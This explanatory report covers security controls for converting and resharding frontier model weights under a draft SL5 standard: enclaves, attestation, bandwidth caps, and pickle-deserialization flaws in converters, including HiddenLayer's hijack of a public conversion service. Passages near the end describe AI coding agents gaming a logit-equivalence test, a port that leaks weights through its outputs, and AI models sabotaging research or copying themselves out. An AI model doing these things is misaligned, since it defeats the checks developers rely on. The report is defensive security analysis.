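The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as version 0.1 in March 2026, has the most detailed public rules that a fixed pipeline would have to follow. Its contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The draft describes one network inside another. The outer one, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet. Engineers develop software there, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments. Inside it are the weight enclaves, where stricter rules apply:

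| Subject | Rule inside a weight enclave |
|---|---|
| Code | Only tested and signed programs may run, and interactive coding environments are banned |
| People | Two people must authorize operations on weights, and at least one must belong to the most strictly vetted of five staff tiers |
| Outbound data | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
| Location | Each enclave occupies one facility and has no direct network link to another enclave |
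| Chips | AI chips check the signature on all the code they run and can prove which firmware they started with |

The draft doesn't mention resharding, format conversion or parity testing. Its list of work that belongs in an enclave includes training, inference, fine-tuning, interpretability research and "other operations requiring direct weight access", which would cover all three.

This omission makes it unclear how often two people would have to approve a routine job. At ByteDance's rate of about 190 reshardings a day, approving each one separately would require about 380 signatures a day. But the draft lets each developer decide which commands need two people. A developer could approve a training program once, with a list of permitted layouts, and let it reshard checkpoints as it loads them. Jobs that create a new file or send weights to another site would still need their own approval.

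The ban on interactive coding applies only inside the enclaves, so engineers can still write and debug a converter in the outer network.

### One conversion, step by step

Suppose engineers want to convert a one-trillion-parameter training checkpoint into BF16 files for an inference program. The procedure below combines the draft's rules with a method for releasing encryption keys described in *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a reference design for running models on machines whose operators can't read the weights.

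1. *Request.* The operator fills in a short form, as in this invented example:

```
source:     checkpoint 41200, hash 9f3c...
target:     safetensors, BF16
converter:  version 3.2, hash 71ab...
rules:      model family 7, hash c04e...
tests:      round trip, logit suite 12
```

   To get the source hash, a program hashes every tensor and then hashes the list of results, so 32 bytes identify the whole checkpoint.

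2. *Approval.* Two people sign the request. Their signatures cover every field, so nobody can change the converter or the target afterwards without making them invalid.

3. *Attestation.* A machine in the enclave starts the converter. Its security hardware hashes the firmware, the operating system and the converter, then signs the results in an attestation document. The converter also creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in the document.

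4. *Key release.* The checkpoint on disk is encrypted. A key service compares the attestation document with the approved request. If they match, it encrypts the checkpoint's key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so that only the running converter can use it. An altered converter would have a different hash and would get no key.

5. *Conversion.* The converter decrypts the weights in memory and checks them against the source hash. It rearranges them in FP32, runs the round-trip test and casts them to BF16. A separately written converter repeats the job, and the pipeline stops if any tensor's hash differs.

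6. *Parity test.* Another signed program loads the new files on the chips that will serve the model, runs a stored set of prompts and compares the logits with the reference's. If the test fails, the program ranks the modules most likely to be at fault.

7. *Registration.* The pipeline encrypts the output with a new key. It then signs a registry entry that lists the source, the output, the converter, the test results and the two approvers.

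8. *Clean-up.* The pipeline destroys its temporary files. If it encrypted them from the start with a key held only in memory, erasing that key makes terabytes of leftovers unreadable at once.

9. *Release of the record.* A gateway checks that the outgoing message contains only hashes, metrics and the signed entry, each in a fixed format, and passes it to the outer network. For a model with 2,000 tensors, the message is under 200 kB.

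Protected environments of this kind turn off breakpoints, traces and performance counters, so engineers can't attach a debugging tool when step 6 fails. The signed test program has to include the diagnostics they expect to need.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume that the program isn't secret, because its image is normally unencrypted. The rules for converting a particular model reveal part of that model's architecture, so the pipeline should load them as encrypted input, along with the weights. The same converter can then handle many models, but the rules still need their own review.

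The location of the key service affects who could steal the weights. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the service's policy and decrypt everything. At SL4 and SL5, RAND's recommendations effectively require the key service to run inside the protected environment. A developer can also keep the key service offline until someone needs the weights, which would suit conversion because each job needs the key only briefly. When the developer retires a converter with a security flaw, the key service has to stop accepting that converter's hash.

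### How slowly would stolen weights leave?

The bandwidth limit is there in case everything else fails. The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. For 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits:

- at 10 gigabits per second: 16 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes
- at 1 megabit per second: 16 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The table adds some other sizes for the same trillion-parameter model:

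| Data | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint, 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 13 days | 3.6 years |
| BF16 weights, 2 TB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 185 days |
| Weights quantized to 4.5 bits, 0.56 TB | 7.5 minutes | 12.5 hours | 52 days |
| Record of one conversion, 200 kB | Under 1 millisecond | 16 milliseconds | 1.6 seconds |

A thief who controlled a machine in the enclave could quantize the weights before sending them, so 52 days is a more realistic estimate than 185. Stretching the theft of the 4.5-bit version to a year would require a limit of about 143 kilobits per second. At that rate, the record of a conversion could still be sent out in 11 seconds.

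Having several enclaves weakens the limit. If five enclaves hold the same BF16 weights and each can send 1 megabit per second, a thief inside all five could take a different fifth of the weights from each and finish in 37 days. The developer therefore has to set one limit for all the copies combined.

Conversion would use almost none of this bandwidth allowance, while inference could use most of it. At about four bytes of text per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens per second for all users combined. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its answers and combining results before sending them out. They leave the size of the limit as an open question.

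A bandwidth limit doesn't protect secrets that take up little space. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques behind a model, unlike its weights, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Tensor names and shapes can also reveal some of these techniques, so the full record of a conversion should stay in the SL5 Network.

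### Moving a model to new hardware in another building

Porting a model to another company's chips may mean moving it to another data center. Each enclave occupies one facility, so the weights have to travel on encrypted physical media.

The machines in B first send A an attestation document of only a few kilobytes through the SL5 Network. The key service in A checks the document and encrypts the disk's key so that only those machines can decrypt the key. The pipeline in A then writes the encrypted weights to the disk. Writing 2 TB at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, so most of the delay comes from approvals and travel.

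The courier still needs a guard, even though the disk is encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep encrypted weights for years, until someone breaks the encryption or steals the key. When the disk arrives, a program in B hashes every tensor and compares the hashes with the signed record from A.

The parity test doesn't need a network link between the buildings either. The pipeline in A can run the reference on the test prompts and save its logits on the same disk as the weights, where they add only a few gigabytes to the 2 TB already there. The test program in B then compares them with the port's logits and sends out only the metrics.

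If the test fails because of the port's code, engineers can fix the code outside the enclave, have it reviewed and signed, and send the new version to B over the network without moving the weights. But if the converter is at fault, B may need the original weights to run a corrected version. Sending the 4 TB of FP32 weights and converting them in B would therefore be better, because a bug wouldn't require a second courier. B would then hold the FP32 weights as well as the converted files, but a thief would gain little from the extra precision.

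Couriers are practical for finished models, which a developer might move a few times a month. They are too slow for reinforcement learning or frequent evaluation, which need new weights constantly. The chips for these jobs would have to be in the same facility as the training run.

Training across several sites is even harder. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites exchanging gradients once a day on physical media. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a hostile state and say that new evidence could change the requirement.

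The new chips also have to meet the draft's security requirements. Before accepting a delivery, developers would test a sample to confirm that the host computer can't read the chip's protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip could fail these tests even if the port is numerically perfect. Software can't add most missing security features later, so developers have to request them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

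### Proving which program ran

Attestation identifies the program a machine is running by the hash of its compiled file. Reviewers read the source code, so someone who controls the build system could add code that the reviewers never saw.

A *reproducible build* makes such tampering detectable. Two teams compile the same source code on separate machines and check that the resulting files are identical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the process into compiling the program, packing it into a container with the software it needs, and packaging the container for the protected environment. Every stage has to be reproducible, and a single timestamp in the output can make the files differ. Build tools such as Google's Bazel support reproducible builds. If a reproducible build isn't possible, reviewers can analyze the compiled file and compare it with the source, but this takes more work and judgment.

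A converter is a good candidate for a reproducible build because it only moves and rounds numbers, so it can run on an ordinary processor without the large software libraries that GPUs need. A parity test, however, has to include the complete inference program, including the chip manufacturer's compiler and kernels. If the manufacturer doesn't share the source code for these, the developer can't rebuild them and has to rely on the manufacturer's signature.

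*Build provenance* is a signed statement from the build system about which source code and tools produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework already used for ordinary software, defines several levels of assurance. At its third build level, the build system keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so a malicious build script can't forge the statement. Provenance works even for programs whose builds aren't reproducible, but it is only as trustworthy as the build system that signs it.

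*Model signing* does a similar job for weights. The developer hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so anyone who loads the model can check that the files haven't changed. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the developer signs and encrypts the weights before publishing them, and only a machine that has passed attestation can decrypt them. A signature doesn't show that the weights are correct. Conversion also changes the files, so the old signature no longer applies, and the registry entry in step 7 links the new signature to the old one.

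*Confidential computing* is hardware protection that stops a machine's operator from reading a program's memory, which makes attestation useful. It is well established for ordinary processors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early versions had little memory and needed specially written software, while current ones can protect a whole virtual machine running ordinary programs.

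AI companies already use attestation for inference. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs the company's models in protected virtual machines and has a separate Intel service check the attestation. Google Cloud offers software that lets a user's program confirm what a server is running before sending it an encrypted prompt.

Protection that includes the AI chip is newer. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports finding no ready-made code for securing the whole path from a user's laptop to a model on an H100, so it describes a prototype built to do this. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for government-funded research on confidential computing and attestation for AI hardware, to bring them closer to commercial use.

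### Gaps in current chips

The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't do this on their own, because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment on the host's processor. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks. It is unclear whether suitable chips will be available in time for the task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

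A converter that runs on the host's ordinary processor would conflict with these requirements. Under the draft, weights should arrive at the AI chip encrypted, and only the chip should decrypt them, but this converter would need the decrypted weights in the host's memory. The developer could run the converter on the AI chip instead, but would then depend on the manufacturer's software. Alternatively, the developer could also allow decrypted weights in a protected environment on the processor, but this would give attackers another target. The draft doesn't discuss this choice.

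Signatures show that each operation is approved, but an attacker who controls the host might still combine approved operations in an order that leaks data. Current chips cannot prevent this. The draft describes two possible remedies. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the developer could allow only larger, combined operations that reviewers have checked both separately and together.

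Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either remedy is practical for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability research. Conversion should be easier because a converter repeats the same short sequence of operations for every layer, and the hardware could block anything else. A parity test runs the whole model, so it has the same problem as inference.

### What developers have disclosed

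The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is the published work closest to a conversion pipeline, but it covers only inference. It normally starts with a finished model and recommends destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready. It is a reference design and doesn't show what Anthropic runs.

Anthropic has disclosed some of its controls. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, listed limits on outgoing bandwidth, formal management of software changes and two-party authorization. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic added that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, and that technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. A list of approved programs also restricts what can run on employees' devices.

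These controls overlap with the draft's rules but don't amount to a fixed pipeline. In the February report, the second employee approves a person's access, whereas a fixed pipeline requires two signatures for each specific job. The report doesn't specify what someone with approved access can run. The list of approved programs, as described, covers employees' devices but not the servers that process weights.

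By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production systems come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless error. It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027. In a conversion pipeline, the prototype could confirm which converted model is in service, and the central records could include the registry of conversions.

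None of these documents from Anthropic, Cohere and Google Cloud describes a fixed pipeline for resharding, format conversion or parity testing. The companies may have one and keep it private. Anthropic's public roadmap, for example, omits details that could help attackers. But outsiders have no published example from which to judge how much such a pipeline would cost or how often it would fail.

A small secure facility could run a fixed, audited conversion pipeline. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and protect them from the most capable states, and proposes government-backed pilot sites that run inference but not pre-training. Such a site would need a conversion pipeline from the start, because it would have to receive finished models from elsewhere, convert them for its own chips and test the result.

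## What could make a fixed pipeline unsafe or unworkable?

A fixed pipeline gives a few programs access to the whole model, so a flaw in any one of them can expose all of it. Developers also have to delete the copies these programs leave behind, update the code for new models, and avoid bypassing the pipeline in an emergency.

### Attacks on the converter

A malicious checkpoint can run an attacker's code while the converter is loading it. PyTorch's usual file format is a container with a pickle file inside, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A pickle file can name functions for the loader to call. In an ordinary checkpoint these include a function that builds tensors, but an attacker can name one that runs system commands instead. The loader then calls it with all the converter's permissions, before any later step can examine the weights.

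PyTorch's restricted loader accepts only tensors and an approved list of other types. Before version 2.6, users had to turn it on themselves, and PyTorch's documentation presented it as safe. Security researcher Ji'an Zhou then found that a malicious file could run code even with the restricted loader on, according to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected, and version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

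Another flaw in the restricted loader followed in 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* explains that in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, calls the issue minor and still lists the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable.

The approved list can also become a weakness, because engineers can extend it themselves. If a checkpoint contains a type that isn't on the list, loading stops with an error, and NVIDIA tells engineers to add the type in their own script. NVIDIA's example is a harmless settings container, but an engineer in a hurry might approve a dangerous type. A fixed pipeline should make the list part of the signed code, so that extending it requires review.

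Researchers have found similar flaws in converters themselves. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a speech model converter that could run an attacker's text as Python code. The vendor rejected the report, and Zero Day Initiative published it without a fix. OSV's *CVE-2025-33248* (2026) covers a flaw in a conversion script in Megatron-LM before version 0.15.3, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24249* (2026) covers one in Megatron Bridge before version 0.4.1. NVIDIA has also fixed a flaw in how NeMo reads checkpoints. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the flaw was made public 160 days after it was reported to NVIDIA.

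Malicious code can also be in the files that accompany the weights. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in how Hugging Face's Transformers library loaded the small file that stores the random number generator's state, which it did without the restricted mode. The flaw mainly affects systems with PyTorch versions below 2.6. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a model configuration file that could run code even when the user had disabled custom code. A converter that makes an inference file can skip the random state, but a job that reshards a checkpoint to resume training needs it. The pipeline therefore has to read every accompanying file as plain data.

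### What happened to a public conversion service

In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could take over the entire service that Hugging Face ran to help users replace pickle files with safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public model, and a bot would propose the converted file to the model's owner. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of safetensors, had already listed the PyTorch conversion utility as vulnerable to code execution.

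For HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, researchers gave Hugging Face's conversion service a model that ran their code when loaded. They showed that an attacker could steal the credentials of the service's bot and propose changes in the bot's name to any model on the site. An attacker could also leave code running in the service that altered every model converted afterwards. HiddenLayer tested this last step on a replica, and the company says it didn't leak the credentials or do any damage. It contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that Hugging Face could shut down the service or add safeguards.

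The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organizations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer detected no tampering in one popular Google model but couldn't rule out that someone had used the attack before.

The service had a safety check that rejected a converted file if its size differed from the original's by more than 1%. But the malicious code ran before the check and in the same process, so it could replace the check with a harmless function. Attestation at start-up wouldn't have helped either, because it records the hash of the program that starts, and code that arrives later inside a checkpoint doesn't change that hash.

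A pipeline in a weight enclave is less exposed, because it has no internet connection and its checkpoints come from the developer's own training runs. But an attacker who controls a training machine could plant a malicious checkpoint. The training program should save its tensors in a format that contains only data, so that the converter never has to interpret a pickle. Safetensors is one such format and has a good record so far. Snyk, a vulnerability database, lists no known flaws in the package itself. The converter should also start from a clean copy for every job, hold only the key for that job, and leave the final checks to a separate program.

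Developers still have to install security updates. A pipeline that stayed on PyTorch 2.6.0 would have the fix for the 2025 flaw but not the 2026 one. Old checkpoints make updating harder because NVIDIA's method for rescuing old optimizer state uses Megatron Core 0.15.0, and the flaw in Megatron-LM's conversion script wasn't fixed until 0.15.3. The rescue method doesn't use that script, but the flaw shows why keeping old software is risky. A developer could run the rescue method once, on isolated machines and on checkpoints with verified hashes, and then retire it.

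### Tampering with the model during conversion

An attacker who controls a converter can also change the model. HiddenLayer warned that a hijacked service could degrade a model, replace it, or add a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Nobody would notice by looking at the weights, so the pipeline depends on automatic checks:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
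|---|---|---|
| File size, tensor names and shapes | Missing or misshapen tensors | Changed values |
| Hash of the source checkpoint | Changes between training and conversion | Anything the converter changes |
| Round trip by the same converter | Honest mistakes in moving numbers | Deliberate changes, because the converter can fake the result |
| Output hashes from a separate converter | Any changed bit | A change that both converters make |
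| Parity test | Damage that affects the test prompts | A backdoor with an untested trigger, or changes within the tolerance |
| Hash check when a server loads the file | Changes after the pipeline signed it | Earlier changes |

Suppose an attacker alters a model so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The logits hardly change on other prompts, so a parity test passes unless its prompts happen to include the phrase. Running a separate converter on the original checkpoint would expose the change without anyone knowing the phrase, because the hashes of the altered tensors wouldn't match.

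Checking one converter against another only works if the two are independent. If both use PyTorch's loader, one malicious checkpoint could take over both. The second converter should have its own code for reading files, and a third program should compare the hashes of their outputs.

Quantization makes the comparison harder because some methods compute their scales by running sample text through the model. Activations depend on the chip and kernels, so two correct converters might compute slightly different scales and produce different files. The pipeline could have one program compute and record the scales, then give them to both converters. If both converters use the same arithmetic, their outputs should then match bit for bit. The shared scales could still be bad, so the parity test remains necessary.

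### Leftover copies

RAND lists extra copies of the weights among the ways an attacker can avoid a company's main defences. Some copies are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copy, but the security team may not know about them or may not protect them well. Others are accidental, such as training checkpoints left on disk after a run or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete. RAND gives the example of Uber, where attackers got into backups of user data kept in a less secure environment.

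Conversion can easily add to the problem. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB in BF16. If the second converter also writes its result to disk, that adds another 2 TB, and a round-trip test that saves its FP32 output adds 4 TB. One job would leave 8 TB of new files, of which the servers need only 2 TB.

Most of these files are avoidable. The second converter can process one tensor at a time, record its hash and discard the data. This doesn't require much memory, since a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns takes about 1.1 gigabytes in FP32. The round-trip test can work the same way. Resharding at load time removes another source of copies.

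But it can't remove all of them. Servers that need a different format still need a converted file, and a change in the training software may force engineers to save old checkpoints again. NVIDIA's rescue method writes a complete new training checkpoint, so the developer has two until someone deletes the old one. For a trillion-parameter model, the new checkpoint would be at least 12 TB.

Automatic deletion can deal with the rest. The pipeline would give every output an expiry date in its registry, and engineers would have to renew any they still use. Another program would regularly compare the files in storage with the registry and report any that weren't listed. Destroying a copy's encryption key would also make its backups unreadable, as long as nobody has saved the key elsewhere. This would also help with discarded hard drives, which RAND says companies have often failed to wipe properly.

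Developers may want to keep the source checkpoints so that they can repeat the job if they find a bug in a converter. These checkpoints can stay in the enclave, encrypted, with their keys offline. Unrecorded copies are more dangerous, and a fixed pipeline makes them less likely because engineers no longer write files with their own scripts.

### Keeping up with new models

The code in a fixed pipeline has to change when a model's architecture does, and AI now writes some of these changes. Netflix, for example, adapts open models for uses such as recommendations and search (Netflix engineers Li, Liu and colleagues, February 2026). According to sysdesign-wiki's *Scaling LLM Post-Training at Netflix* (2026), it runs its own faster versions of these models instead of Hugging Face's. Each new model family, such as Qwen3 or Gemma3, therefore needs a new port.

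Netflix gives much of this work to AI coding agents. According to the post, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Logit equivalence as agent automation gate*, an agent changes the port and a test program feeds random inputs to both the port and the Hugging Face version. If the logits don't match within a tolerance, the agent tries again. Netflix says "agents can iterate autonomously until the implementation is correct". The wiki itself estimates that the time to port a new model family falls from days or weeks to hours.

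A faulty port can pass this test if its errors fall within the tolerance. According to the wiki, the test also doesn't check gradients directly, and a port could match the logits but still train badly, for instance by sending too much work to a few experts. An agent might also learn to pass the test without fixing the port, so it shouldn't be able to change the tolerance or see all the test inputs in advance.

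The test doesn't need trained weights, so it can run outside an enclave. An agent could try hundreds of versions there, and reviewers would have to read only the last one.

Reviewing that version could still become the slowest step. If an engineer takes ten working days to write a port and reviewers take two, review accounts for a sixth of the total. If an agent writes the port in half a day, review accounts for four fifths. But the total has fallen from 12 days to two and a half, so a developer can keep a careful review and still finish much sooner. Reviews will back up if faster porting leads engineers to request many more ports, because the number of reviewers won't grow as quickly.

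AWS has tried to limit how much code each port changes. Its *Canonical Model* gives engineers and AI agents a template based on OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model. Labels in the code separate the parts that divide work among chips, which should stay the same, from the parts that depend on the model. A reviewer could use a program to confirm that the code for dividing work hasn't changed, and spend their time on the model-specific code.

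The guide repeatedly warns agents not to guess. They must check each tensor's name and shape against the checkpoint, and stop and ask if they aren't sure how to split or transpose a matrix. A wrong choice won't crash the program, and AWS says the resulting bug can take days to find, while asking takes minutes. Agents also mustn't fill gaps with plausible default settings, because these can hide a feature that the model needs.

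Two details of AWS's process would be awkward for a secret model. In this guide, AWS tests attention and experts with real checkpoint weights, so a developer would have to run those tests in the enclave or use realistic substitute weights. For some models, AWS's compiler also puts numbers from the checkpoint, such as the scales for 8-bit weights, into the compiled program. A new checkpoint may therefore require a new build and signature even if the code hasn't changed.

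### Auditing a short list of rules

Conversion is easier to review if the instructions for each model are only a list of rules, and a separate program, the engine, carries them out. Here is an invented example for the fused gate and up matrix of Llama 3.2 1B, stored on a single chip:

```
source:  decoder.layers.*.mlp.linear_fc1.weight, 16384 × 2048
rows 0–8191:      model.layers.*.mlp.gate_proj.weight
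rows 8192–16383:  model.layers.*.mlp.up_proj.weight
type:             BF16
```

The engine would accept only a few operations, such as joining, splitting, reordering, transposing and rounding. The conversion rules couldn't open a network connection, read other files or contain new weight values. Before starting, the engine would check that the rules use every number in the source checkpoint exactly once, except in cases on an approved list, such as tied embeddings.

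An AI agent that wrote these rules could make mistakes, but it could do far less damage than one that wrote a Python converter. For instance, it could swap the gate and up matrices. The engine would accept the swap because every row is still used once, but a test on random weights would catch it. Planting a chosen backdoor would be much harder, because the agent could only rearrange numbers already in the model.

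Existing converters are close to this design. AWS's sample mapping has four entries that cover eight tensors, and Megatron Bridge's rules for Qwen3 are mostly pairs of names. But AWS's rules call loading functions written in Python, and GPT-OSS needs special functions to unpack its 4-bit weights and pad some of its matrices. New operations like these would have to go into the engine and get a full review. After that, other models could use them without new code.

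The approach doesn't work for ports, because a list of rules can't express a new kind of attention. In AWS's template, all eight sections contain some code that depends on the model. A port also reads the weights and produces output, so an attacker could try to write one that hides pieces of the weights in its answers. The enclave's bandwidth limit would slow the leak, but reviewers still have to look for it.

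Thiergart and colleagues classify AI models as a kind of insider threat if they might sabotage research or copy themselves out of a secure system. Their draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, but its first version has no measures specific to this threat. If an AI model writes code for the pipeline, a developer could use a second model to help review it, but the two might miss the same faults, especially if they are versions of the same model. At a minimum, human reviewers should approve changes to the engine, the tests and any code that can send data out.

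### Outages and launch deadlines

A developer could build a good pipeline and then bypass it whenever it got in the way. RAND notes that systems requiring several people's approval often have another route for urgent access, and that companies tend to protect these routes less well. An attacker could even create the emergency by disrupting an important service, which might lead engineers to connect a debugging device to a machine that is supposed to stay isolated.

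On a pessimistic view, companies will reject the most expensive controls, adopt weaker ones and treat them as equivalent. One company might sign its converter but let it accept any Python script as an option. At another, the second approver might click "yes" without reading the request. Both could say that they had a signed pipeline with two-person approval. Anthropic's bandwidth limits are a real control, but they fall short of SL4 because they aren't enforced in hardware.

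Even organizations with strict rules find it hard to keep systems isolated. Many secret and top-secret government networks run automatic tests for accidental connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that such connections happened about 300 times a year. RAND doesn't present this as a measured average, but the figure still suggests that developers should test an enclave's isolation continuously instead of trusting its design.

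Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to account for competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating quickly. They spent nine months on workshops and research with this in mind, and their technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. They want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They therefore focus on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, and keep ordinary software development outside the weight enclaves. They also invite companies to propose secure, practical approaches.

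There is little public data on how much such an environment slows engineers down. Anthropic built its prototype of key workflows under extreme security largely to find out. But developers can avoid many conversion delays by planning ahead. The names and shapes of a model's tensors are settled when training starts, often months before launch. At that point, engineers can write the converter, test it on random weights, and get it approved before trying it on an early checkpoint. Conversion would delay a launch only if the architecture or the serving software changed late.

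Most outages don't require a new conversion either. If a new model file or port is faulty, the operator can return to the previous signed version, which has already passed its tests. The operator needs no new approval if the developer has authorized such rollbacks in advance. The deletion program should therefore keep the old version until the new one has proved reliable.

Some emergencies will still require new code in the enclave, for example to fix a security flaw or a fault that appears only with the real weights. A faster procedure could move the request to the front of the queue and have reviewers on call, while still requiring two signatures, a hash check and the usual limits on outgoing data. Any special permission should expire automatically after a few hours.

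Exceptions also have to be very rare, because resharding is common. At ByteDance's rate of 190 jobs a day, an exception for one job in 100 would mean almost 700 a year, and engineers would soon treat them as routine. At one in 10,000 there would be about seven a year, few enough for the security team to investigate each one and change the pipeline so that the same problem doesn't need another exception.
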